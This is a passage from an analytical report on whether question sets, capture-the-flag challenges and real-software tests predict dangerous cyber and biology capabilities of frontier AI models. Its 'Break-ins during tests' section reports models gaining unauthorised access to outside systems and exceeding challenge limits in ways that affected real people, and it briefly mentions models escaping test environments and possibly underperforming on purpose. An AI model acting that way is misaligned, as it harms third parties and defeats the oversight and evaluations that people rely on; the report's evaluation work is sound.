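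Question sets play such a small part partly because the thresholds all describe something a model does, or helps a person do, and a model can answer questions perfectly without doing either. Microsoft's scale explicitly places a model at the lowest of its four levels if it can gather security information by answering questions but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

OpenAI's tests follow fairly directly from its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum lists CTF challenges and a cyber range for OpenAI's Deep Research system, and CTF challenges and expert red-teaming for its o1 model. A cyber range can at least partly test whether a model can automate a whole operation. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", includes models that can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Neither a question set nor a CTF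 challenge with a planted flaw could establish that a model has this capability.

Hands-on tests also fall short when the threshold is defined by uplift, meaning how much a model helps people. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another uses only ordinary tools such as search engines. Only two of the roughly 40 publications in the Frontier Model Forum's appendix include an uplift study, both published by Meta in 2024. Most developers therefore infer uplift from what the model can do alone. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but accepts that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It also notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift.

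### Beam's cyber rating

Reflection AI based the cyber rating of its open-weight model Beam on hands-on tests. It used no cyber question sets, although it used four question sets in its biology assessment. The hands-on tests were 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular. Forty challenges each test a single skill, and the other ten require a long, multi-stage attack. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

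The challenges separated the models well. The two strongest open-weight models solved 31 of the 50, and the weakest solved six. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-highest number of these. But Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most models solved all or nearly all of them. That doesn't fit well with Reflection AI's description of Beam as reliable at routine exploitation, and it suggests that some of Beam's failures came from the harness, which the company had not tuned for cybersecurity.

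Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam's average success rate on single tasks ranged from 43% to 60% depending on the category, but it didn't complete any of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and didn't materially change the threat "in its tested form".

That qualification matters because anyone can download and modify Beam. Reflection AI gave the model cyber-specific refusal training but doesn't report how often it refused the hacking challenges. The company concedes that a better harness could raise the score substantially, but argues that the drop between medium and hard challenges is too steep for this to change the overall conclusion. That argument is plausible for the long scenarios, but it would be more convincing if the company had repeated the tests with a tuned harness and the refusals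 removed.

The rating also depends on what other models can do. Reflection AI rates cyber risk as "Limited" if a model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond that of comparable open-weight models. This makes sense for judging the effect of one more release, because attackers could already use those models. But the comparison group gets stronger over time, so if each new model is only slightly better than the last, every release could be rated "Limited" while the total risk keeps growing.

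### A low score with an early expiry date

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) used Cybench as its main evidence on whether models would help human attackers. Its framework has a "yellow line", past which a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a "red line", past which development or deployment should stop. As of July 2025, no model it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber risk. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25% of the Cybench challenges.

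The laboratory ran each challenge once, with a limit of 30 messages and three flag submissions. These limits were tight by the standards of Kassianik and colleagues' later tests. In 83 of the 90 successful attempts, the first flag submitted was correct. The laboratory took this as a sign that models generally couldn't correct their mistakes, but the message limit may be partly responsible, since it left little room for corrections.

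The laboratory also tested models in 15 more realistic attack scenarios, which included known flaws in real software, networks with several machines, and web firewalls. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 32 scenarios but kept Cybench as the test of uplift. Its summary still describes models that solve easier challenges but consistently fail those that need long plans or complex reverse engineering. Three months earlier, the best published Cybench score had reached 82%. Differences in the models and in the harness could both explain the contrast, but one laboratory's low score does not guarantee that models elsewhere are equally limited.

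### Question sets as a screen

Even if hands-on tests determine the conclusion about risk, question sets may still help testers choose which models to test. Suppose four of a tester's 20 models can do some dangerous task, and a question set flags 16 models for hands-on testing, including all four dangerous ones. The tester could then skip the four unflagged models without missing a dangerous one.

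| | Can do the task | Cannot do the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Cleared | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The screen flags all four dangerous models, but it also flags 12 that are not dangerous, so only a quarter of its flags are right. Anyone who treated a flag as proof of danger would be wrong about those 12. The screen is still acceptable for choosing which models to test hands-on, because the second test will clear them. The two tests don't really conflict when a question set flags a model and a hands-on test then clears it.

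Screening models with the question set first saves money only if the cost of the question set, as a fraction of the cost of the hands-on test, is smaller than the share of models the screen clears. If q is the cost of running the question set on one model and h is the cost of the hands-on test, giving all 20 models the hands-on test costs 20h. When the screen clears four of them, screening first costs 20q + 16h, which is cheaper only if q is less than a fifth of h.

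Screening models with questions first saves little money when the hands-on test is a set of CTF challenges. At Kassianik and colleagues' limit of $2.10 per attempt, running 39 challenges three times costs at most about $246 per model. If the question set cost $20 per model, screening all 20 models would cost $400 and avoid four hands-on tests costing up to $984 in total. The tester would save less than $600, which hardly justifies even a small risk of missing a dangerous model. Screening makes more sense before an expensive test, such as a long cyber range run, weeks of expert red-teaming or a controlled trial with human participants.

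Screening is also more useful when there are many models and few of them are dangerous. If 12 of the 20 models could do the task and the screen still flagged three-quarters of the harmless ones, it would flag 18. Two-thirds of the flags would now be correct, although the screen had not improved, and only two hands-on tests would be avoided. Screening is most useful for a developer with hundreds of early model versions, or for someone checking the many modified copies of open-weight models. A company about to release one leading model should skip the screen and run the hands-on tests.

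Shanghai AI Laboratory's results provide real scores for trying out a screen. The lab tested 18 models on four question sets and Cybench. It ran some models with reasoning both on and off, making 21 versions in total. Six versions solved at least 20% of the Cybench challenges. That threshold can stand in for the dangerous task here, although it doesn't measure danger.

| Screening rule | Versions flagged | Flags that were right | Capable versions missed |
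|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% on SecEval | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| At least 75% on SecEval | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| At least 84% on OpsEval | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Raising the SecEval cut-off from 70% to 75% removes every false alarm, but the screen then misses DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest Cybench score. The lower cut-off is the better screen, even though half its flags are wrong. The best rule in the table uses OpsEval, which covers general IT operations rather than security specifically. This fits the Grok results, where biology questions predicted Cybench scores at least as well as cyber questions did. All three cut-offs were chosen using the Cybench scores they are meant to predict, so they would probably do worse on new models.

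Across the 21 versions, the rank correlation between SecEval and Cybench is 0.73, close to the figure for the five Grok models. Among the six best on Cybench, it falls to 0.28. That lower figure is very uncertain because these six differ by only one or two challenges. Still, it fits the earlier finding that question sets are better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking the strongest. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same scores on CyberMetric (88.8%) and SecEval (70.1%), but one solved only one Cybench challenge and the other solved eight.

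### What would make a screen miss a capable model?

A screen that caught four out of four dangerous models may still be unreliable. If it caught only half of all dangerous models, it would still catch the first four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). To show that a screen rarely misses, testers need many dangerous models, which they have to find by running hands-on tests on the models the screen cleared as well as those it flagged.

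A low question score is also less reassuring when the model can look facts up, and training on hacking tasks could raise practical ability without raising question scores. Turning on reasoning can also affect the two kinds of score differently. When Shanghai AI Laboratory did this for Qwen3-8B, the model's SecEval score fell from 68.3% to 63.2%, but it solved two Cybench challenges where it had previously solved none. A screen that flagged models scoring above 65% on SecEval would have flagged the version that solved no challenges and cleared the one that solved two. The numbers are small, but Qwen3-32B also solved more challenges with reasoning, seven instead of two, while its SecEval score rose by only about a point.

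A capable model could score below the cut-off for reasons unrelated to its ability. If it refuses to answer questions about attacks, those answers are marked wrong, which may lower its score enough. Faulty marking can have the same effect. When Reflection AI ran its biology question sets, some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking program would have treated their answers as missing if the company had not removed the dollar signs first. A model could also answer badly on purpose, and METR suggested retesting Nova Premier without safeguards to rule this out.

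A clearance can also go out of date. If a better harness appears later, a cleared model may become able to do the dangerous task even though its question score hasn't changed. The tester would then have to lower the cut-off and retest some of the cleared models.

Spot checks can limit the damage when a screen clears dangerous models. Suppose a screen clears 400 models and the tester picks 40 of them at random for a hands-on test. If none can do the dangerous task, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the cleared models can. There could still be about two dozen dangerous models among the other 360. That may be tolerable if "dangerous" means solving a few more CTF challenges, but not if it means breaking into a power company.

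## Do capture-the-flag scores predict results on real software?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) scores seem to predict results on real software fairly well until models solve almost every challenge. After that, the leading models all have the same score, so it can't be used to predict how they will differ. Two Claude models have perfect scores on Cybench, but one is far better at attacking a simulated company network and exploiting flaws in Firefox.

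### What a CTF challenge leaves out

A CTF challenge is closer to real hacking than a multiple-choice question, but it's still a proxy. The designer plants a flaw, so it makes sense for a model to keep looking even after 50 commands have turned up nothing. In a real program, an attacker's search may be failing because the code has no usable flaw.

The planted flaw also makes false alarms cheap. Suppose a model checks a program function by function, recognises 90% of exploitable flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound functions:

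- In a CTF program with 20 functions, one of them flawed, it averages 0.9 real flaws and 0.19 false alarms, so 83% of its flags are right.
- In a real program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it averages nine real flaws and about 100 false alarms, so 8% of its flags are right.

The model is equally good in both cases. In the CTF challenge, it can test the one or two flaws it suspects against the server, and wrong guesses don't count against it. In the real program, someone has to work through about 109 reports to find nine real flaws, unless the model can check the reports itself by building exploits.

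Real targets are also much larger, and an attack on one takes many linked steps. In *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test made of multi-stage attacks, Irregular reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail at putting the tasks in order or fixing errors from their own earlier actions. This suggests that tests of single tasks overestimate the risk, because they miss these failures, though Irregular concludes that such tests underestimate it.

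Nobody defends a CTF server either, so a model can send a hundred wrong inputs without penalty, whereas a company's security team might lock it out after the first few.

Models may also remember the answers to old challenges, as DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently did in one run. New contests avoid this problem because a model can't have memorised the solutions. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes Claude's results in several of them. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in a HackTheBox contest and 32 of 41 in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students. It solved none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, though about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing. The results show how much a CTF score depends on which challenges the tester picks.

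Memory may matter more in tests built on published flaws from real software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one security benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The score may have dropped partly because the model had fewer chances to recall known flaws, but the new version could also be harder.

### Two perfect Cybench scores

Anthropic reports results on 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all ten attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, with 30 attempts at each challenge. Anthropic considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. It had found grading errors that counted successful attempts as failures.

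AISI tested both models on "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which gave the models ten runs each, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. The difference in finishes could be luck. If the models were equally good and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. But the newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, and the same calculation for six successes gives 0.5%. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer version is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and Cybench scores were too close to the maximum to show it.

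The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview has confused comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps, which made the two companies' models look equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. The stronger version went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, and put the stronger version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturation, which hid much of the difference.

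AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and no other model had finished any. An early version also failed a harder external test described in Anthropic's system card. It could escape from closed environments with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

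Testers could reduce saturation by writing harder CTF challenges, and AISI's expert-level tasks did still leave Mythos Preview some room to improve. But AISI's results for open-weight models suggest that saturation isn't the only problem. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the range "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

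Both open-weight models therefore did worse on the long attack than their short-task scores would suggest. A low token limit on the short tasks doesn't seem to be the reason, because each model still matched the same Claude model when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. Still, one would expect this pattern if a long attack requires planning and recovery that short tasks hardly test.

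Ranges can saturate as well. AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, already can't separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

### CyberGym and the Firefox test

Tests on real software can distinguish models that Cybench can't. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger a known flaw using a short description of it. Anthropic gave its models one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview solved 83%, Opus 4.6 67% and Sonnet 4.6 65%.

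However, CyberGym scores may have little room left to rise. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's flaw descriptions are too vague, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score. It suspects the true limit is lower because the instructions don't clearly restrict the model to the described flaw. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the target program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures are therefore probably crashes through the wrong flaw, a difference that wouldn't matter to an attacker.

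The gap between the two Claude models is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, from a note in Anthropic's card for a newer model. That would reduce Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9, unless the change that raised Opus 4.6's score would also raise Mythos Preview's.

Anthropic's Firefox test is harder, because a crash alone doesn't earn full marks. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, which Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed in the next version. It has to use them to take control of the program. Full control earns 1 and a controlled crash earns 0.5. Anthropic ran five attempts from each group, or 250 per model. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the system card, gives 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6, a much wider gap than on CyberGym.

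Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group it started from, so the 250 attempts are less varied than they look. Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test. Mythos Preview stayed ahead, and Anthropic reports that it could use four different bugs to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had with the two bugs present. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had originally identified them as the best bugs but got stuck trying to exploit them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone. If that's right, Sonnet 4.6's original score depended largely on two bugs it couldn't exploit.

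The test also makes the attack easier than a real one. The model attacks only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. A real attacker would have to escape the sandbox too.

The Firefox bugs show why finding flaws and exploiting them need separate tests. Opus 4.6 could find the crashes, but in earlier work it turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A capture-the-flag score combines the two skills, and most challenges are so small that finding the flaw is unusually easy.

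### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test without planted flaws. The model faces real systems, such as a database, a web service or a physical phone, with their normal defences where the set-up allows. Irregular fixes the goal, the starting position and the tools, but the model chooses its method. In one challenge, the model has the access of an ordinary phone app and must obtain a file the app isn't allowed to read. Finding a hidden string proves success, as in a CTF challenge, but here nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so the overall score combines the ability to find flaws with the ability to exploit them.

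Real systems change as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish them, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the test, run at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the company's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, are therefore a poor basis for comparison with newer models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on one snapshot of 226 challenges, along with two other tests.

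| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
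| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two models look fairly similar on single tasks. On the multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often, and on FrontierCyber it solved two and a half times as many challenges, a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was already near the top of the first two single-task categories, which left little room to show improvement. The third category, evasion, left plenty of room because both models failed about half of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra did no better there. Progress in finding and exploiting flaws evidently doesn't guarantee progress in avoiding detection, which CTF challenges don't test.

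The difficulty ratings look unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. Irregular has no known solutions to go by, so it has to predict each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it and adjust the estimate afterwards. Until models solve fewer of the challenges rated harder, the total score is more useful than the scores for each level.

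GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on FrontierCyber, but a perfect score may be unachievable because the software in some of the unsolved challenges may have no flaw that leads to the goal. The Elite challenges, which neither model solved, could be too hard for today's models or impossible for anyone.

ExploitGym has a similar problem, though all its tasks start from known flaws. Its designers told Epoch AI that only perhaps 60–70% of those flaws let an attacker take control. The commentator thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. If 65% of the tasks are solvable, it solved about 60% of those. ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, was by then essentially saturated, only months after Epoch AI had welcomed it as one of the new tests that could still distinguish between leading models.

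### Do the rankings match?

Anthropic's April system card lists scores on both Cybench and CyberGym for four Claude models, the cleanest comparison available. Anthropic ran both tests itself.

| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox test | Average steps on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 15.2% | 16 |
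| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 84% | 22 |

Cybench and CyberGym never rank any two of these four Claude models in opposite orders. Counting the tie at 100%, their rank correlation is 0.95, higher than the 0.7 between WMDP-Cyber and Cybench for the five Grok models. A CTF score may therefore predict performance on real software better than a question score predicts performance on CTF challenges. Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, because successive Claude models have probably improved at everything at once.

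The benchmarks agree less on the size of the gaps between models than on the models' order. From Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the Cybench score rose by seven points and the CyberGym score by 14. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the Cybench score didn't change, while the CyberGym score rose by 16 points and the Firefox score by almost 69. Someone who saw only the Cybench results would conclude that progress had slowed and then stopped, while the models were making their largest gains on real software.

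Capture-the-flag rankings may hold up less well when the models come from different companies. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash did better than Claude Opus 4.8. But on AISI's range, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from the same generation as Flash, fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much older model than Opus 4.8. This evidence is weak because the two DeepSeek models differ and the spending limit on Cybench held Opus 4.8 back. Still, a fixed budget covers many more attempts with a cheaper model, which helps on a short puzzle but may not help much with a long attack.

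Only one pair of the newer tests has scores for the same three models, and both tests rank those models in the same order. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for CyScenarioBench and for CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities that others have already published. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and 89.6%, Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored 67.6% and 81.3%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and 78.3%. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six, so the match is mild evidence at best.

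*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CVE Rediscovery covers 1,829 vulnerabilities. With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the scores. Memorization might affect them, since all the answers are public. Because the total number of vulnerabilities is known, unlike in a count of new discoveries, the test can measure the share each model missed, which was 10.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 18.7% for Opus 5.5.

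Companies' scores may not be comparable even when the test has the same name. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Irregular had confirmed CyScenarioBench scores were comparable between companies. By November, a footnote on Anthropic's page stated that each company's scores came from different tasks. The page's 61% score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber therefore doesn't show that the model is weaker than Opus 5.5.

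### What do newly discovered flaws prove?

A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has done the real task that benchmarks imitate. Nobody planted the flaw, and there was no published solution for the model to remember. Such discoveries are good evidence that a model is dangerous, but they don't reliably show which of two models is more dangerous.

The value of flaws found in real software depends first on who confirmed them. During the FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system and built an attack that could run commands on the server. It also found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, with the browser's content sandbox switched off, and another that let a phone app alter text messages it was only allowed to read. Irregular checked that the attacks achieved their goals and is reporting the flaws to the vendors. Attacks checked this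 way are stronger evidence than a model's written report of a suspected flaw, though Irregular did the work with OpenAI, whose model it was testing.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gave a more independent assessment. They confirmed one low-severity flaw from Mythos Preview's search of their code and found that four other reports were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. Curl is a very hard test because many people have audited the code and other AI scanners had already searched it, so one flaw may have been nearly all that was left. The result is a reason not to judge Mythos Preview by its most impressive finds, but it can't show how the model compares with another on code that nobody has searched before.

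False alarms also affect how much work is left for people. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both considered Mythos Preview's false alarms few, even though four of curl's five reports were wrong. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real. In the earlier example with 10,000 functions, a model that could test all 109 of its flags would spare people most of the work of rejecting the 100 false ones. Two models that recognise the same flaws could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker with little time or expertise.

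People still contribute a great deal to most discoveries. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as finding unknown flaws with minimal human steering, but someone has to choose the target, set up the harness and judge which findings matter. The security company XBOW used ten experts to evaluate the model. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI-run attack tests, so it benefits when he calls those benchmarks "totally saturated", but his account also suggests that a result may reflect a team's work rather than the model's ability alone.

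The most serious problem with a count of discoveries is that it has no denominator, such as the amount of code searched. Epoch AI looked at 21 large organisations and found that they recorded about 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 as the 2025 average. Glasswing members had received Mythos Preview the month before, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work. Searching 3.6 times as much code with a model no better than the last one could have raised the count by the same amount. The increase therefore shows that large-scale AI-assisted searching finds many flaws, but not how much a better model contributed.

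The other missing figure is the total number of flaws in the program. One way to estimate it is borrowed from ecologists, who count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones are in a second catch. Suppose one model finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The first model would then have found about 60% of them.

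This estimate works only if the two models search independently, and they usually won't, because both find the obvious flaws first. Their lists then overlap too much, so the estimated total is too low and both models look better than they are. If both models missed 200 subtle flaws, the calculation would not reveal them.

The same reasoning applies to a claim Anthropic made for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 found and the firm confirmed had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Together, the other models found the remaining five in six. To judge how many bugs Mythos 5.2 missed, one would need to know what share of the other models' bugs it failed to find. Without that figure, the claim shows that Mythos 5.2 finds some bugs the other models miss, but not that it finds more bugs overall.

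Bug counts from successive searches of the same program are hard to compare. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, quoted by Help Net Security, said that each round of work with Claude left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. The later model faced a harder search, so the counts may understate its advantage. But developers keep adding new code with new bugs, and the two searches may have differed in size. A fair comparison would give both models the same version of Firefox and the same budget.

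XBOW came closer to that by testing models on flaws it already knew about, so it could count the ones they missed. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 of 100 flaws without the source code, Mythos Preview would have missed 29. But XBOW found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often achieved equal or better results for less money. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the tester fixes the number of tokens or the cost.

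XBOW's results also help explain why scores on questions and small puzzles predict so little about work on larger systems. Mythos Preview performed worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. Many real weaknesses come from how a system is set up or how its parts interact, even when each part is sound. A model can't discover those from a few lines of code in a question, and a small CTF server has few parts that can interact.

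Sometimes testing whether models can find any flaw in a real system doesn't separate them, because they all pass. When AISI had several leading models attack a copy of its own cloud systems, every one of them found something worth fixing.

### Break-ins during tests

Some models under test have entered real organisations' systems, which shows that their hacking ability exists outside staged tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during evaluations that one partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a CTF challenge in nine of AISI's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos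 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* adds similar cases involving Meta's Muse Spark and involving OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents can't be used to rank models by hacking ability. A model can cause one only if its testers leave it a way out, so a stronger model in a properly sealed test would cause none. The public also learns of an incident only if someone searches the records, as Anthropic did when it found its fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed. Finally, the number of incidents depends on how readily a model oversteps its instructions, not only on how well it hacks.

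## Do biological question scores match results on biological tasks?

Biological question scores match results on biological tasks only loosely, and the evidence is much thinner than in cybersecurity. A hacking test ends with a captured flag or a crashed program, but nearly all biological tests end with an answer, a plan or a computer file, and nobody checks whether it would work in a laboratory.

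### What biology can measure

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, mainly tests recall. Troubleshooting questions come closer to practical work. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory procedure with a deliberate error and picks the correction that makes it work. BioLP-bench also uses procedures with errors, but the model has to find and explain the error in its own words, and another language model marks the answer. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems in virology experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no others. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, so luck matters far less than on WMDP-Bio.

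In computer-based agent tasks, the model gets software tools and has to produce something with them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the best-known set, ABC-Bench, which includes design problems with DNA sequences. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another, BioBasicsBench, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

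| Kind of test | Example | What it produces | Physical result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | WMDP-Bio | A chosen letter | No |
| Troubleshooting questions | ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench, VCT | A chosen or written answer | No |
| Agent tasks | ABC-Bench | A computer file | No |
| Data interpretation | BioBasicsBench | A reading of existing data | Not from the agent |
| Planning trial | People write a laboratory plan | A document | No |
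| Laboratory trial | People do laboratory work | Cells, DNA or a harmless virus | Yes |

Making the questions more realistic lowers scores, as it did in cybersecurity. In *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, models have to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, and often have to find the relevant paper or file first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. Because the format and the tasks changed together, the drop doesn't show how much the answer options had been helping.

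### Three Amazon models

Krishna and colleagues report scores on the same tests for three of Amazon's Nova models:

| | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| VCT | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |

The two newer models did twice as well as the oldest on BioLP-bench and the VCT, but all three would look equally capable from their WMDP-Bio scores alone, which differed by two points, about the margin of error. Higher scores on WMDP-Bio were still possible, since Grok 4.20 later scored 91%.

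Part of the contrast comes from the benchmarks' scales. Nova Premier's gains over Nova 1.0 Pro look similar when measured by wrong answers, with about 11% fewer on WMDP-Bio and about 13% fewer on BioLP-bench. Nova 2.0 Lite shows a clearer contrast, with no fewer wrong answers on WMDP-Bio but 15% fewer on BioLP-bench.

The VCT's all-or-nothing marking also magnifies small improvements. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability p⁶:

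- a score of 15% means p = 0.73, because 0.73⁶ ≈ 0.15
- a score of 30% means p = 0.82, because 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30

On these assumptions, a nine-point improvement on individual statements is enough to double the VCT score. The improvement is real, and WMDP-Bio scores didn't show it, but it doesn't mean that the newer models have twice as much virology knowledge. A laboratory procedure also tends to fail if one step is wrong, so all-or-nothing marking may be more realistic than marking each statement separately.

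Amazon also had people assess the models. For Nova Premier, the consultancy Nemesys Insights wrote 120 prompts on biological topics, and three experts scored each response without seeing the others' scores. Krishna and colleagues report that the model answered 78 of the prompts directly. The experts gave those answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's danger threshold.

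Nemesys tested Nova 2.0 Lite in a study with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a whole, but found that it noticeably improved the technical parts of participants' radiological plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. None of Amazon's question sets deals mainly with radiological weapons, so the question scores could hardly have revealed this problem.

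Krishna and colleagues don't report the group sizes, the tasks or any numerical results, so the biological finding is hard to assess. They also present it as confirmation that Amazon's safety systems work, which suggests that the safeguards were on and that the model could give more help without them.

### Beam: first on pathogen questions, eleventh on agent tasks

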